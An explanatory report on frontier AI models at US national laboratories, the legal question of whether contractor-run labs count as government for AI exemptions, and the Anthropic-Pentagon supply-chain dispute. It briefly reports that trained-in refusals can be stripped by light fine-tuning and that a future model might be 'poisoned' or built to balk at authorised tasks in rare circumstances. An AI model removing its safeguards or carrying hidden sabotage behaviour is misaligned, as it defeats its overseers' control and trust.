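# US National Laboratories and Frontier AI Companies: Joint Work and the Question of Who Developed the Model

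## National laboratories, AI models and exemptions by owner

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories. Since 2024 they have worked increasingly closely with the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The clearest example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which the government owns and a contractor runs. In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived there with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's April 2026 article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases held the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of o3, a model that OpenAI had trained. The weights were loaded onto the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Since August 2025 Venado has been on a classified network, with access to some of the country's most sensitive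 nuclear data.

If the laboratory only runs the file it received, most people would say the model is OpenAI's. The answer is much less clear if the laboratory trains the model further on nuclear test records that no AI company could publish or sell, and the changed weights never leave the building. This could matter in law, because a statute or treaty might restrict powerful AI systems but exempt those that a government owns or developed. Someone would then have to decide whether the altered model's development counts as the work of a government or of a company.

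### The department and its laboratories

The laboratories go back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. After the war the United States set up an Atomic Energy Commission and a system of national laboratories to continue the research. The Department of Energy (DOE) now oversees that system. Its online directory, *Office of Science Laboratories*, lists ten laboratories that do mostly basic science, such as particle physics at Fermilab near Chicago. Three more work on nuclear weapons, and the remaining four have other specialities, including nuclear energy in Idaho and renewable energy in Colorado.

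US national laboratories are usually government-owned and contractor-operated, meaning that the government owns the site and a separate organisation runs it under contract. The University of Chicago, for example, runs Argonne National Laboratory through a company, UChicago Argonne LLC. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only one that the government both owns and operates.

The three weapons laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that Congress established in 2000. The NNSA says it designs and maintains the US nuclear stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons, responds to nuclear emergencies and supplies the reactors that power the Navy's nuclear ships. NNSA (2024) counted more than 65,000 federal and contract employees.

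Los Alamos, founded in 1943, develops nuclear weapons and looks after existing ones. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California opened in 1952, and its director must report to the government each year on whether the stockpile is safe, secure and effective. Sandia National Laboratories, with main sites in New Mexico and California, concentrates on the safety, security and reliability of the weapons. All three also do much other research, including cybersecurity and materials science.

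Computing is central to this work because the laboratories no longer test weapons by exploding them. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and has since relied on old test data, smaller experiments and simulation. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that his colleagues can give a simulated weapon any "disease" they choose and then detonate it in a thousand variations.

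### Why weapons laboratories want commercial models

For most of their history, these laboratories were at the forefront of computing. Los Alamos scientists used ENIAC, one of the first digital computers, to test whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and in 1976 the laboratory installed one of the earliest supercomputers, the Cray-1. But frontier AI was developed elsewhere. "We find ourselves not in a leadership role here," Aric Hagberg, the leader of the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox. He added that this was the first time that had happened on a really big scale.

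Money explains much of the change. In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), an interview with the laboratory's magazine, the then director of the Los Alamos office for national security AI said that a typical university might have 50 or 100 of the graphics chips (GPUs) on which AI runs, while Venado has about 2,500. The companies spend billions on their machines, and Pruet thought they were so far ahead that partnership with them was "the only possible path". He was not entirely comfortable with this, and warned that leaving the engines of scientific progress to private industry could produce a very different country.

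In OpenAI's recorded talk *Building the Future of AI* (2026), the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Thom Mason and Kim Budil, described an "inverse problem". After the Second World War, the government held new technologies such as nuclear energy and radar, and had to work out how to pass them to industry. Private money now drives AI development, and the government has to work out how to benefit from it.

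Commercial models will not meet every need of a weapons laboratory without modification. The directors expected ordinary business software to improve without their help, since laboratories handle finances and maintenance much as any large organisation does. But industry has little reason to build tools for weapons work, which has no commercial market, and classification makes it hard for outsiders to try. The directors also compared their dealings with AI companies to an academic partnership between peers, whereas they had traditionally treated industry as a supplier or as a recipient of laboratory inventions. Both points affect who counts as a model's developer. A customer who buys a service usually leaves the product unchanged, but a laboratory that needs abilities no other customer will pay for has a reason to add them itself, and a peer may well do part of the building.

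### From training to use

How much a laboratory contributes depends on the stage at which it joins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides general-purpose AI development into stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

The first costly stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. The process takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Venado, the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025, has 2,560 combined processor-and-GPU chips for AI work, according to NNSA (2025). It can run a frontier model, but it would be small for pretraining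 one compared with the companies' own machines.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which the developer then refines. Much of this refinement is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A company does a lot of fine-tuning before it releases a model, and anyone who later holds the weights can do more. For example, a hospital could fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, and a weapons laboratory could fine-tune one on its test records.

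The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while one round of fine-tuning for a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, reportedly cost about $10,000. A laboratory that fine-tunes a company's model may therefore account for very little of the total spending, but spending is an imperfect guide to who gave a model a particular ability. The same report found that by early 2026 improvements were coming increasingly from work done after pretraining, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

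The next step is deployment, which means making the model available for real work. The developer or the customer first combines the model with other components, such as a chat window, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a search tool or a library of documents. The result is called an AI system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Connecting a model to a library of classified reports can greatly change what it can tell a user without changing its weights. Adaptation is the general term for any change to what a finished model knows or does, from attaching documents and tools to further training.

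Last, somebody runs the model. Each time a user types a question, a computer uses the weights to calculate an answer. Hosting a model means running the finished model without changing its weights.

### Why it matters who holds the weights

Most customers never hold the weights of a leading model. They send questions over the internet to the company's machines, and the company can keep records, refuse requests or close the account. A customer who has the weights can run the model without going through the company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the case of theft, in which an adversary who steals the weights obtains the model's abilities without doing any of the research behind them.

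Anyone who holds the weights can also change how the model behaves. Some safeguards are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a holder can run the model without them. Other safeguards are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. These are only slightly harder to remove. *AI Security Priorities* reports that researchers have removed them with relatively few fine-tuning examples and without reducing the model's abilities.

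Los Alamos is a known, legitimate holder of the model file, and a contract can forbid uses that the file makes possible. But having the file still gives the laboratory more practical control over the model. Venado has no connection to the wider internet, so a company could not monitor its model there or switch it off from its own offices. It would have to rely on the terms of its agreement and on people on site.

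### Exempting by owner and exempting by use

A law or treaty on AI can exempt systems in two main ways. An owner-based exemption depends on who owns, develops or operates the system. A hypothetical clause might read, "This treaty does not apply to an AI system that a government owns, develops or operates." A use-based exemption depends on what the system is for, as in the hypothetical clause "This treaty does not apply to an AI system that serves only national defence."

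States have understandable reasons to want one or the other. The usual reason is sovereignty, which *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, uses to explain why that law leaves out systems designed exclusively for military or national security purposes. Another is secrecy, because an outside inspector who queried a model trained on weapons data might learn something about the weapons. States also fear dependence. Pruet compared AI with oil and food, which a country cannot risk letting somebody else control, and a government that thinks this way is unlikely to welcome a foreign inspector's veto over its own models.

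The case against exemptions is also strong. *Taxonomy to Regulation* calls the European omission a dangerous gap, on the grounds that unregulated military AI can greatly increase geopolitical risk. An owner-based exemption also rewards relabelling. If a limit applies to company models but not government models, a company and a friendly government both gain from describing a joint model as the government's.

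General-purpose models make either kind of clause hard to apply. Use is a difficult test because one set of weights serves many purposes. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out that training fixes a model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. Weapon systems already in the field use models that began in civilian settings, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025).

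Venado's users first applied o3 to a wide range of scientific work. After the machine moved to the classified network, its tasks included the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. Under the hypothetical defence clause, the treaty could have covered the same weights in June but not in September. Whether biological protection is "only national defence" would also be open to dispute.

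Ownership looks like a firmer basis for exempting a warship or a reactor, which normally has an identifiable owner and builder, than for exempting a model, which is a file that can be copied. OpenAI offered o3 to the public while another copy was at Los Alamos. If an owner-based exemption covered every copy of the model, a commercial product would escape the rules because a government ran it somewhere. If it covered only the government's copy, two identical files would have different legal positions, which is odd but workable. A copy that the laboratory has altered is a harder case, because it is no longer identical to anything the company sells, yet most of its abilities still come from the company's training.

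### Six words that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating several different relationships to a model as if they were one. For the purposes of an exemption they need separate meanings:

- Owned: who has the legal rights in the model, wherever the file happens to be.
- Developed: who did the work that gave the model its abilities.
- Operated: who runs the model from day to day.
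- Funded: who paid for the work, in money, staff or computing time.
- Hosted: whose machine the model runs on.
- Controlled: who can decide what the model may do, who may use it and when it stops.

Funding, control and ownership do not always go together in practice. Companies can contribute resources to a government programme. In October 2026 Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were putting resources into a consortium for the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to speed up science with AI. The government can also control access to a model without owning it. In July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) described in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*,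 although Anthropic and OpenAI still owned the models.

The choice of verb can therefore decide whether a model is exempt. In the hypothetical owner-based clause, "develops" would not exempt o3 at Los Alamos as long as the laboratory did not change the weights, because OpenAI developed the model. "Operates" might exempt that copy without any further training, provided that the contractor's staff who run the machine count as the government.

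## Whether a national laboratory is part of the government

US courts have long had to decide whether a contractor's staff count as "the government", and some of the cases involved the weapons laboratories. Courts have ruled on whether a state could tax the company that ran Sandia and whether a physicist could sue the university that ran Livermore. Their answers differ, largely because the question came up for a different purpose in each case.

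### How the arrangement works

The management contract goes back to the early atomic programme. The government wanted both control over the production of nuclear material and the skills of private industry, so the Atomic Energy Commission hired outside organisations to run sites it owned. DOE took over the system in 1977. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), a tax case about contractors at Sandia and Los Alamos, describes the system in detail. The contracts in that case date from the 1970s, but the basic division of roles has lasted.

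The government owns the equipment as well as the land and buildings. When one of the contractors bought an instrument for its laboratory, title passed directly from the seller to the government, which also bore the risk of loss and controlled what happened to the instrument afterwards. Under those terms, a supercomputer ordered by a contractor would be federal property.

The contractor employs the scientists, supervises them and directs the details of their daily work. Federal officials set the general direction and approve some decisions in advance. Sandia, for example, needed written permission for any purchase above $100,000, while Zia, a company that did maintenance and management work at Los Alamos, only had to submit its spending for approval once a year.

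The money a contractor spends is federal from the start. The Treasury made funds available in a special bank account, the contractor drew on the account to pay its staff and suppliers, and the government owned the balance. Most contractors also earned a fixed fee. Sandia Corporation, then a subsidiary of the telephone equipment maker Western Electric, took no fee and owned nothing except $1,000 in US bonds.

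The government disclaimed liability for injuries that the contractors' employees caused, and maintained that those employees could not bring labour grievances against it. But it accepted liability for the contractors' properly incurred costs, and at Livermore DOE agreed to cover court judgments against the University of California, which then ran the laboratory. Someone with a complaint might therefore have to sue the contractor, even if DOE eventually paid.

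The operators have changed since then. Lawrence Livermore National Security, whose founders included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel, took over Livermore in 2007. National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a Honeywell subsidiary, took over Sandia in 2017. Triad National Security, which the University of California formed with Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle, took over Los Alamos in 2018.

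Only the National Energy Technology Laboratory has no such operator. If its federal employees trained a model, few people would dispute that the government had trained it.

### The official category

The other 16 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, a category that the government's purchasing rules define. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, such a center meets a special long-term research need that neither an agency's own staff nor its ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. The sponsoring agency funds and monitors the center and is responsible for its overall use. (The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *RFO Part 35 Model Text* (2025), a rewrite of these rules, moves them to sections 35.401 to 35.409.)

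A center is closer to the government than a normal supplier. It has access to sensitive government data, other companies' proprietary data, and federal equipment and property. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It should not use its privileged position to compete with private companies, and it may work for other customers only when the private sector cannot supply what they need.

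Both sides of the argument can cite this definition. The regulation describes a center's tasks as "integral to the mission and operation of the sponsoring agency", which sounds like a description of a government department. But it also describes centers as a way to use private-sector resources. The operator may be a university, a non-profit body or an industrial firm, and it runs the center either as an autonomous organisation or as a separate unit of its parent.

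### From the laboratory's status to the status of its work

The simplest argument for exempting a laboratory's model has two premises:

1. A national laboratory is part of the government.
2. Whatever a part of the government develops, the government develops.

If Los Alamos is part of the government, then a model developed there is government-developed. This inference is hard to dispute, since a government can only act through its parts. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the laboratory is part of the government.

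A more modest version of the argument is that the contractor is a separate body but works for the government, on federal property and with federal money. On this view, the work belongs to the government, just as a house belongs to the family that hired the builders. But the family did not build the house, and an exemption for systems that a government "develops" seems to be about building.

### Incorporation into the government

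*New Mexico* is the strongest case against the claim that a laboratory is part of the government. The state charged businesses 4% of their gross receipts, plus a matching tax on property they used in the state, and it exempted federal agencies. It wanted to tax Sandia Corporation, Zia and Zia's construction subsidiary. The federal government let the state tax the fees the Los Alamos companies earned, but in 1975 it sued over the rest. It argued that the contractors were spending Treasury money on federal property, so the state was in effect taxing the United States, which the Constitution does not allow.

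A trial court agreed with the government, an appeals court reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the state. The justices held that a contractor shares the government's immunity only if the two "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities", at least for the activity that the state is taxing. Neither federal money nor federal title to the property met that test. The contractors had not become "constituent parts" of the government, because they were privately owned companies that placed orders in their own names and officials did not run their daily operations.

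The ruling is a limited guide to AI. Tax immunity deprives a state of revenue, so the Court had a reason to keep the immunity narrow. Also, the two Los Alamos companies did support work, while the University of California, which ran the research, was not a party. But Sandia Corporation managed an entire weapons laboratory, did only federally sponsored research and took no fee, and it still lost. The Court noted that Sandia and its parent, Western Electric, gained expertise, licences to some inventions and paid orders for Western Electric's products.

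Two years into the lawsuit, the government and its contractors had amended their contracts to describe each company as a federal agent "for certain purposes". The Court called this an obvious attempt to strengthen their case. It observed that the government still refused to formally designate the companies as agents, because it wanted industry's expertise without subjecting the contractors to burdensome procurement rules. An American court would probably be similarly suspicious if a company and a laboratory simply wrote "government-developed" into an AI agreement.

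The ruling may not cover everything a laboratory contractor does, because the test looks at the particular activity. In *Kern-Limerick v. Scurlock*, a 1954 case that the justices distinguished from Sandia's, a contractor bought goods openly as the government's purchasing agent. Officials approved each purchase, and only the government owed the price. The Court treated these as sales to the United States, although the contractor was not otherwise part of the government. By analogy, a laboratory contractor that is generally separate from the government might still act as the government in one AI project, if officials approved every important step and the government itself took on the resulting obligations.

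### Day-to-day supervision

Injury claims raise the same problem, since people can sue the United States for its employees' negligence but not for a contractor's. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Orleans* (1976). A boy in Ohio was hurt in a car crash on the way home from an outing that a neighbourhood centre had organised. The local anti-poverty council behind the centre received all its money from a federal agency, so the boy and his father sued the United States.

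The Court ruled against them unanimously. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the question was whether the government supervised the council's day-to-day operations, and that federal funding and compliance with federal standards were not enough to decide it. A critical element was the government's power to control the "detailed physical performance" of the work. The federal agency had once stopped the council's money until the council reorganised and appointed a new chairman, but this did not make the council federal. Burger compared the case with an earlier one about a county jail that held federal prisoners. The jail had to follow federal rules and admit federal inspectors, but its guards remained county employees.

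Under this test, a weapons laboratory looks rather like the jail. It follows detailed federal rules, including security rules, but its own managers direct the staff. The government acknowledged in the New Mexico litigation that its contractors might be "independent contractors" when they directed daily operations and supervised employees. But the Ohio ruling relied heavily on Congress's wish to keep anti-poverty work under local control, and Congress had no such wish for nuclear weapons.

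The test could also produce different results for two models at the same laboratory. Suppose DOE officials chose the training data for one model, reviewed its progress every day and decided when to stop, but for the other only approved a budget and read the final report. The case for treating the first project as the government's own work would be much stronger. Anyone applying the test would therefore need records of how each project was run, as well as the contract for running the laboratory.

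### Who pays in the end

Federal money is the most obvious reason to think of a laboratory as governmental, but courts have given it less weight than one might expect. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), Doe, a mathematical physicist, had sued the university in federal court. He said it had agreed to employ him at Livermore, then broken the agreement after deciding that he could not get the necessary security clearance from DOE. The university replied that it was an arm of the state of California and that the Eleventh Amendment, which limits such suits against states, protected it.

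An appeals court let Doe's suit continue, reasoning that DOE would pay any damages and California would lose nothing. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, holding that what mattered was who would be legally liable for the judgment, even if someone else reimbursed them. The justices noted that California would still be a state if it bought insurance against pedestrians stumbling on the steps of its Capitol.

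This makes federal payment weaker evidence that a laboratory is part of the federal government. DOE had agreed to bear the cost of lawsuits, and Doe had lost the job because of DOE's clearance rules, but the university was still a separate institution that could itself owe damages. Its lawyers claimed that it was part of California's government, and the Court left open whether that was correct. A private company now runs Livermore and would find it harder to claim state immunity, though the distinction between being liable for damages and paying them still applies.

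The federal government's role as payer mattered more in *United States v. Washington* (2022), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Hanford, a former nuclear weapons production site where private contractors employ most of the clean-up workers. In 2018 Washington State passed a compensation law that covered only those contract workers. The law presumed that the clean-up had caused certain illnesses unless clear and convincing evidence showed otherwise, and this presumption lasted for the worker's lifetime. The federal government paid the contractors' compensation claims and estimated that $17 million to $37 million depended on the outcome of the case.

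The Court unanimously struck down the law because it singled out the federal government and its contractors for costs that other employers did not bear. A neutral law would not have failed just because it raised federal costs. The decision gives some support to the more modest argument, since the Court recognised that a burden on a contractor can be a burden on the government. But sharing this protection did not make the contractors part of the government, and it does not mean that their work is the government's work. The state's law also treated contractors' workers differently from direct federal employees, whom it excluded because Congress had not allowed states to cover them.

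### Who has the records

The case closest to a dispute over a model file is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court case about access to research data. A private group of doctors and scientists had studied diabetes treatments with about $15 million in federal grants. Their results suggested that a widely debated drug raised the risk of death from heart disease. Critics requested the raw data, some 55 million records, under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to "agency records".

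The Court held, by seven votes to two, that these were not agency records. An agency must first create or obtain a record, and the government had done neither with the disputed data. It had paid for the study and had the right to inspect the data and take permanent custody of them, and its drug regulators had relied on the published findings, but this was not enough while the researchers kept the files.

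If courts treated weights the same way, federal funding of a laboratory's training run would not by itself make the weights a government record. But the diabetes researchers had a grant, which supports someone else's work for a public purpose. The majority contrasted grants with procurement contracts, through which the government acquires property or services for its own direct use. A contract to run a weapons laboratory is much closer to procurement, and its terms may give the government title to what the laboratory produces.

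Another difficulty is that the words "create or obtain" cover models the government did not develop. An agency that received a copy of o3 would have obtained it, even though OpenAI had done all the training. Possession of a model is therefore poor evidence that the government developed it.

Justice Brennan, dissenting with Justice Marshall, proposed a broader approach that considered how important a record was for understanding what the government did and how closely the government was linked to it. The link would depend on where the impetus for the record came from, who funded it, how far the government supervised its creation and how much control the government kept afterwards. By most of these measures, the government would be closely linked to a model that DOE requested, paid for and locked inside a classified network. Brennan's approach lost, so it is not the law on public records, but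 it is a better guide to who was responsible for a model than possession alone.

### The case for looking at substance

Together, the decisions make it hard to argue that a contractor-run laboratory is automatically part of the government under US law. But they arguably don't address what is distinctive about a weapons laboratory. The council in Ohio served its own community, and the diabetes researchers pursued a medical question that private doctors also cared about. The central job of Los Alamos is to design and maintain weapons that only the government may have. The government pays for this work, sets its goals, owns the site and decides who may see its secrets.

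The reasons for an exemption also apply regardless of who employs the staff. If a state wants to keep foreign inspectors away from nuclear weapons data, it matters little whether the scientists handling the data work for the federal government or for Triad. An exemption that covered an identical laboratory with federal employees but not Los Alamos would leave the same secrets exposed at Los Alamos.

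Courts have occasionally accepted an argument of this kind. In *Livingston v. United States* (1960), which the government cited in *New Mexico*, an atomic energy contractor had worked for a fee of one dollar. A lower court called it the Atomic Energy Commission's "alter ego" and exempted it from a state tax, and the Supreme Court upheld the result without an opinion. Later justices confined the ruling to its "extraordinary" facts, chiefly the finding that the contractor got no benefit from the contract. A modern operator that earns a fee would struggle to qualify for the same exemption.

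The strongest reply to the argument from substance is that the government chose the contractor arrangement and benefits from it. In an earlier tax case, *United States v. Boyd*, the Court remarked that the Atomic Energy Commission knew how to run a plant with its own employees and had decided not to. DOE still has that option, since it runs the National Energy Technology Laboratory itself. The government has treated its contractors as separate from itself in hiring, purchasing and injury claims, so it is in a weak position to argue that they are part of it when an exemption is available.

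That reply is weaker under a treaty. These cases interpret the US Constitution and US statutes, so they would not bind another country or an international tribunal. The other parties would probably object if the United States broke a limit on AI at Los Alamos and then blamed a private company. But if they held the US government responsible for what the laboratory did, they would have difficulty arguing that the laboratory was too private to qualify for a government exemption.

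Legislators can also settle the matter in advance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred states from taxing the Commission's "activities", and in 1952 the Supreme Court held that this word covered the work of management contractors, whose contracts were in most relevant respects the same as those of Sandia and Zia. Congress repealed the provision in 1953, and the contractors lost their statutory exemption even though their work and sites had not changed.

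## A company's model on a government machine

The announcements about o3 at Los Alamos describe the laboratory as hosting a model that OpenAI made, and they mention no change to its weights. By that account, any control the government gained came from having the weights on its own machine. Staff across Livermore, by contrast, had access to Anthropic's model Claude as a service in February 2026, when the president ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

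### From the agreement to the classified network

OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratories on 30 January 2025. *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft, its preferred supplier of computing, to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The wording allowed for a newer model than o1, and the weights that arrived in May were o3's.

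OpenAI and Los Alamos had already used the laboratory's biology facilities to assess whether the most advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that it had helped assess o1's reasoning, and that people across the national laboratories already used OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, including designing new materials and quantum algorithms. The new part of the collaboration was putting a copy of a model on Venado, a machine that would soon hold nuclear secrets. The laboratory said from the start that Venado would move to a classified network.

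OpenAI discussed nuclear security separately from its list of uses in medicine, energy and basic physics. It called this work "highly consequential" and promised a "careful and selective review of use cases", along with safety advice from OpenAI researchers who held security clearances. The company evidently expected some say in how the weapons laboratories used its model, but it did not explain whether its reviewers could forbid a use or only comment on it.

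On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the classified network. Vox dates Venado's move to that network to August, while the laboratory said only that it had happened earlier in the year. Vox also reported that the move cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using the machine. Those scientists lost access because the people in charge of Venado had always intended it for secret work, and the change required no action by OpenAI.

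### Venado and its users

Venado, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with Nvidia chips, began operating in 2024. Besides its AI chips, it has 920 chips with only ordinary processors. Vox put its speed at about 10 quintillion calculations per second and ranked it 22nd in the world in April 2026, down three places from the previous August.

Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine. They type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. The announcements of the agreement name no other machine. Livermore's staff use o3, but this does not show that Livermore has its own copy, because they may be using the one at Los Alamos remotely.

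The reported uses include both current work and hopes. Teresa Robbins, the acting head of the NNSA, said in the August announcement that the agency was using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, design better experiments and run its facilities better. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, wondered in conversation with Vox whether AI could help find a high explosive that does nothing when dropped, or weapon components that are cheaper and safer to manufacture. Demand was heavy from the beginning. Gary Grider, the computing director, said he was surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it".

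Vox does not say that anyone trained o3 on the records of old nuclear tests, although some descriptions of Venado could give the impression that the laboratory trains o3. Vox says the records are now "training data for artificial intelligence", and an Nvidia vice president, Ian Buck, called the machine a "frontier AI factory". The laboratory might use the records to train other, more specialised models.

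In July 2026, NNSA (2026) presented plans for two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Mission is for weapons research and Vision is for less sensitive science. Vox had expected both to start work in the summer of 2026, but the NNSA now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. In its announcement, the agency describes the laboratory and the two companies as joint designers of the hardware but does not say whose AI models the machines will run.

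### What hosting changes

A laboratory does not take part in developing a model only by hosting it, because a copy of the model's weights contains the same numbers wherever it runs. OpenAI may have prepared a special version of o3 for Los Alamos, as Anthropic did for national security customers with its Claude Gov models, but OpenAI would have made that version too.

Running a company's model on its own machine gives the laboratory a lot of practical control. OpenAI and Los Alamos have said little about how this works on Venado, but a lawsuit about the Pentagon and Claude Gov produced a detailed account of a comparable arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. These facts concern the Pentagon's systems, and OpenAI's terms may be different, but one would expect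 most of the same facts to hold on any network that a model's maker cannot reach.

Anthropic's part ended when it supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic could not open, alter or shut down the model, or see what users typed. A monitoring program gave prompts a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

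An installed model also stays the same until somebody replaces it, so Anthropic could not send the Pentagon a small correction the way a software company sends a bug fix. It had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies then tested before anyone used it for real operations. A host can therefore keep an old version even if the company would prefer otherwise, but it depends on the company for a better one. OpenAI has released much more capable models since o3, and they will reach Venado only if somebody installs them there.

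### Terms that the announcements leave out

How far these practical powers are also legal rights depends on the contract between OpenAI and the laboratory. The announcements of January and August 2025 do not cover:

- the licence, including how long it lasts and which kinds of weapons work it permits
- the price, and what Microsoft contributed
- whether Los Alamos may fine-tune o3, and who would own the altered weights
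- whether OpenAI has to supply newer models
- who may read the records of what users ask
- whether OpenAI's reviewers can veto a use
- what happens to the weights when the agreement ends.

The fine-tuning term matters most in deciding who developed the model, because a laboratory that may only run o3 remains a host rather than a developer, however long it keeps the file. The veto matters most for control. OpenAI cannot reach the machine from outside, so it keeps real power over it only if its cleared staff can forbid a use. If they can only advise, the company keeps little beyond the right to sue.

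### The dispute over Claude

Livermore used Claude as a service, and a dispute that began outside the laboratory threatened its access. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were negotiating over a new military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its contracts for military work had always contained both.

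Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly practical reasons. According to the emails in the court record, the company thought that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions when the consequences of a mistake were so serious. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said he accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

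The Pentagon's main objection was to Anthropic deciding how the military could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in a meeting on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

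The Pentagon later raised more specific fears. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

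On 27 February President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The Energy Department had not been part of the dispute, but it complied within days. The NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded if they were using Anthropic's models, and it sent the company stop-work orders. The instruction would have applied to NNSA-funded work at Livermore. The NNSA took these steps even though it had recently built a nuclear-risk classifier with Anthropic and the two had worked well together.

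### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had labeled it under two different laws. The California case covered one of the labels and the president's order to all agencies, while the Washington, D.C. case covered only the other label.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order and the first label on 26 March. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the agencies from enforcing the president's order or keeping any instruction based on it, including instructions to contractors, so DOE could not avoid the ruling by leaving the matter to the companies that run its laboratories. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

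On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that DOE was one of the agencies that had unlawfully cut off Anthropic. She did not find this of some others, such as NASA and the Department of Commerce, because their measures were not final decisions.

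Much of Lin's ruling concerned what Anthropic could physically do to a model after delivering it. The government first warned that the company might shut Claude down during an operation, but by the end it had largely dropped this argument because nobody could show how Anthropic would access the model. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before handing it over. Lin replied that almost any software supplier could do that. In her view, the law was about covert sabotage, and openly arguing over contract terms does not make a supplier a saboteur. She also noted that the day after the label became official, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

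The court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second label, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority ruled this way because the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary.

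The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about how much to infer from an open argument over terms. Lin had good reason to reject the idea of a remote shutdown, which the undisputed facts had ruled out. The fear about future versions is harder to dismiss, because a company decides how its next model will behave, and a customer's tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same worry would apply to any supplier's model, including whatever OpenAI next delivers to Los Alamos.

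On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. DOE is not allowed to enforce the president's order, and by October Anthropic was among the companies contributing to the department's Genesis Mission. Because DOE accepts Claude while the Pentagon treats it as a security risk, a national laboratory that takes on a Pentagon project could be subject to both positions.

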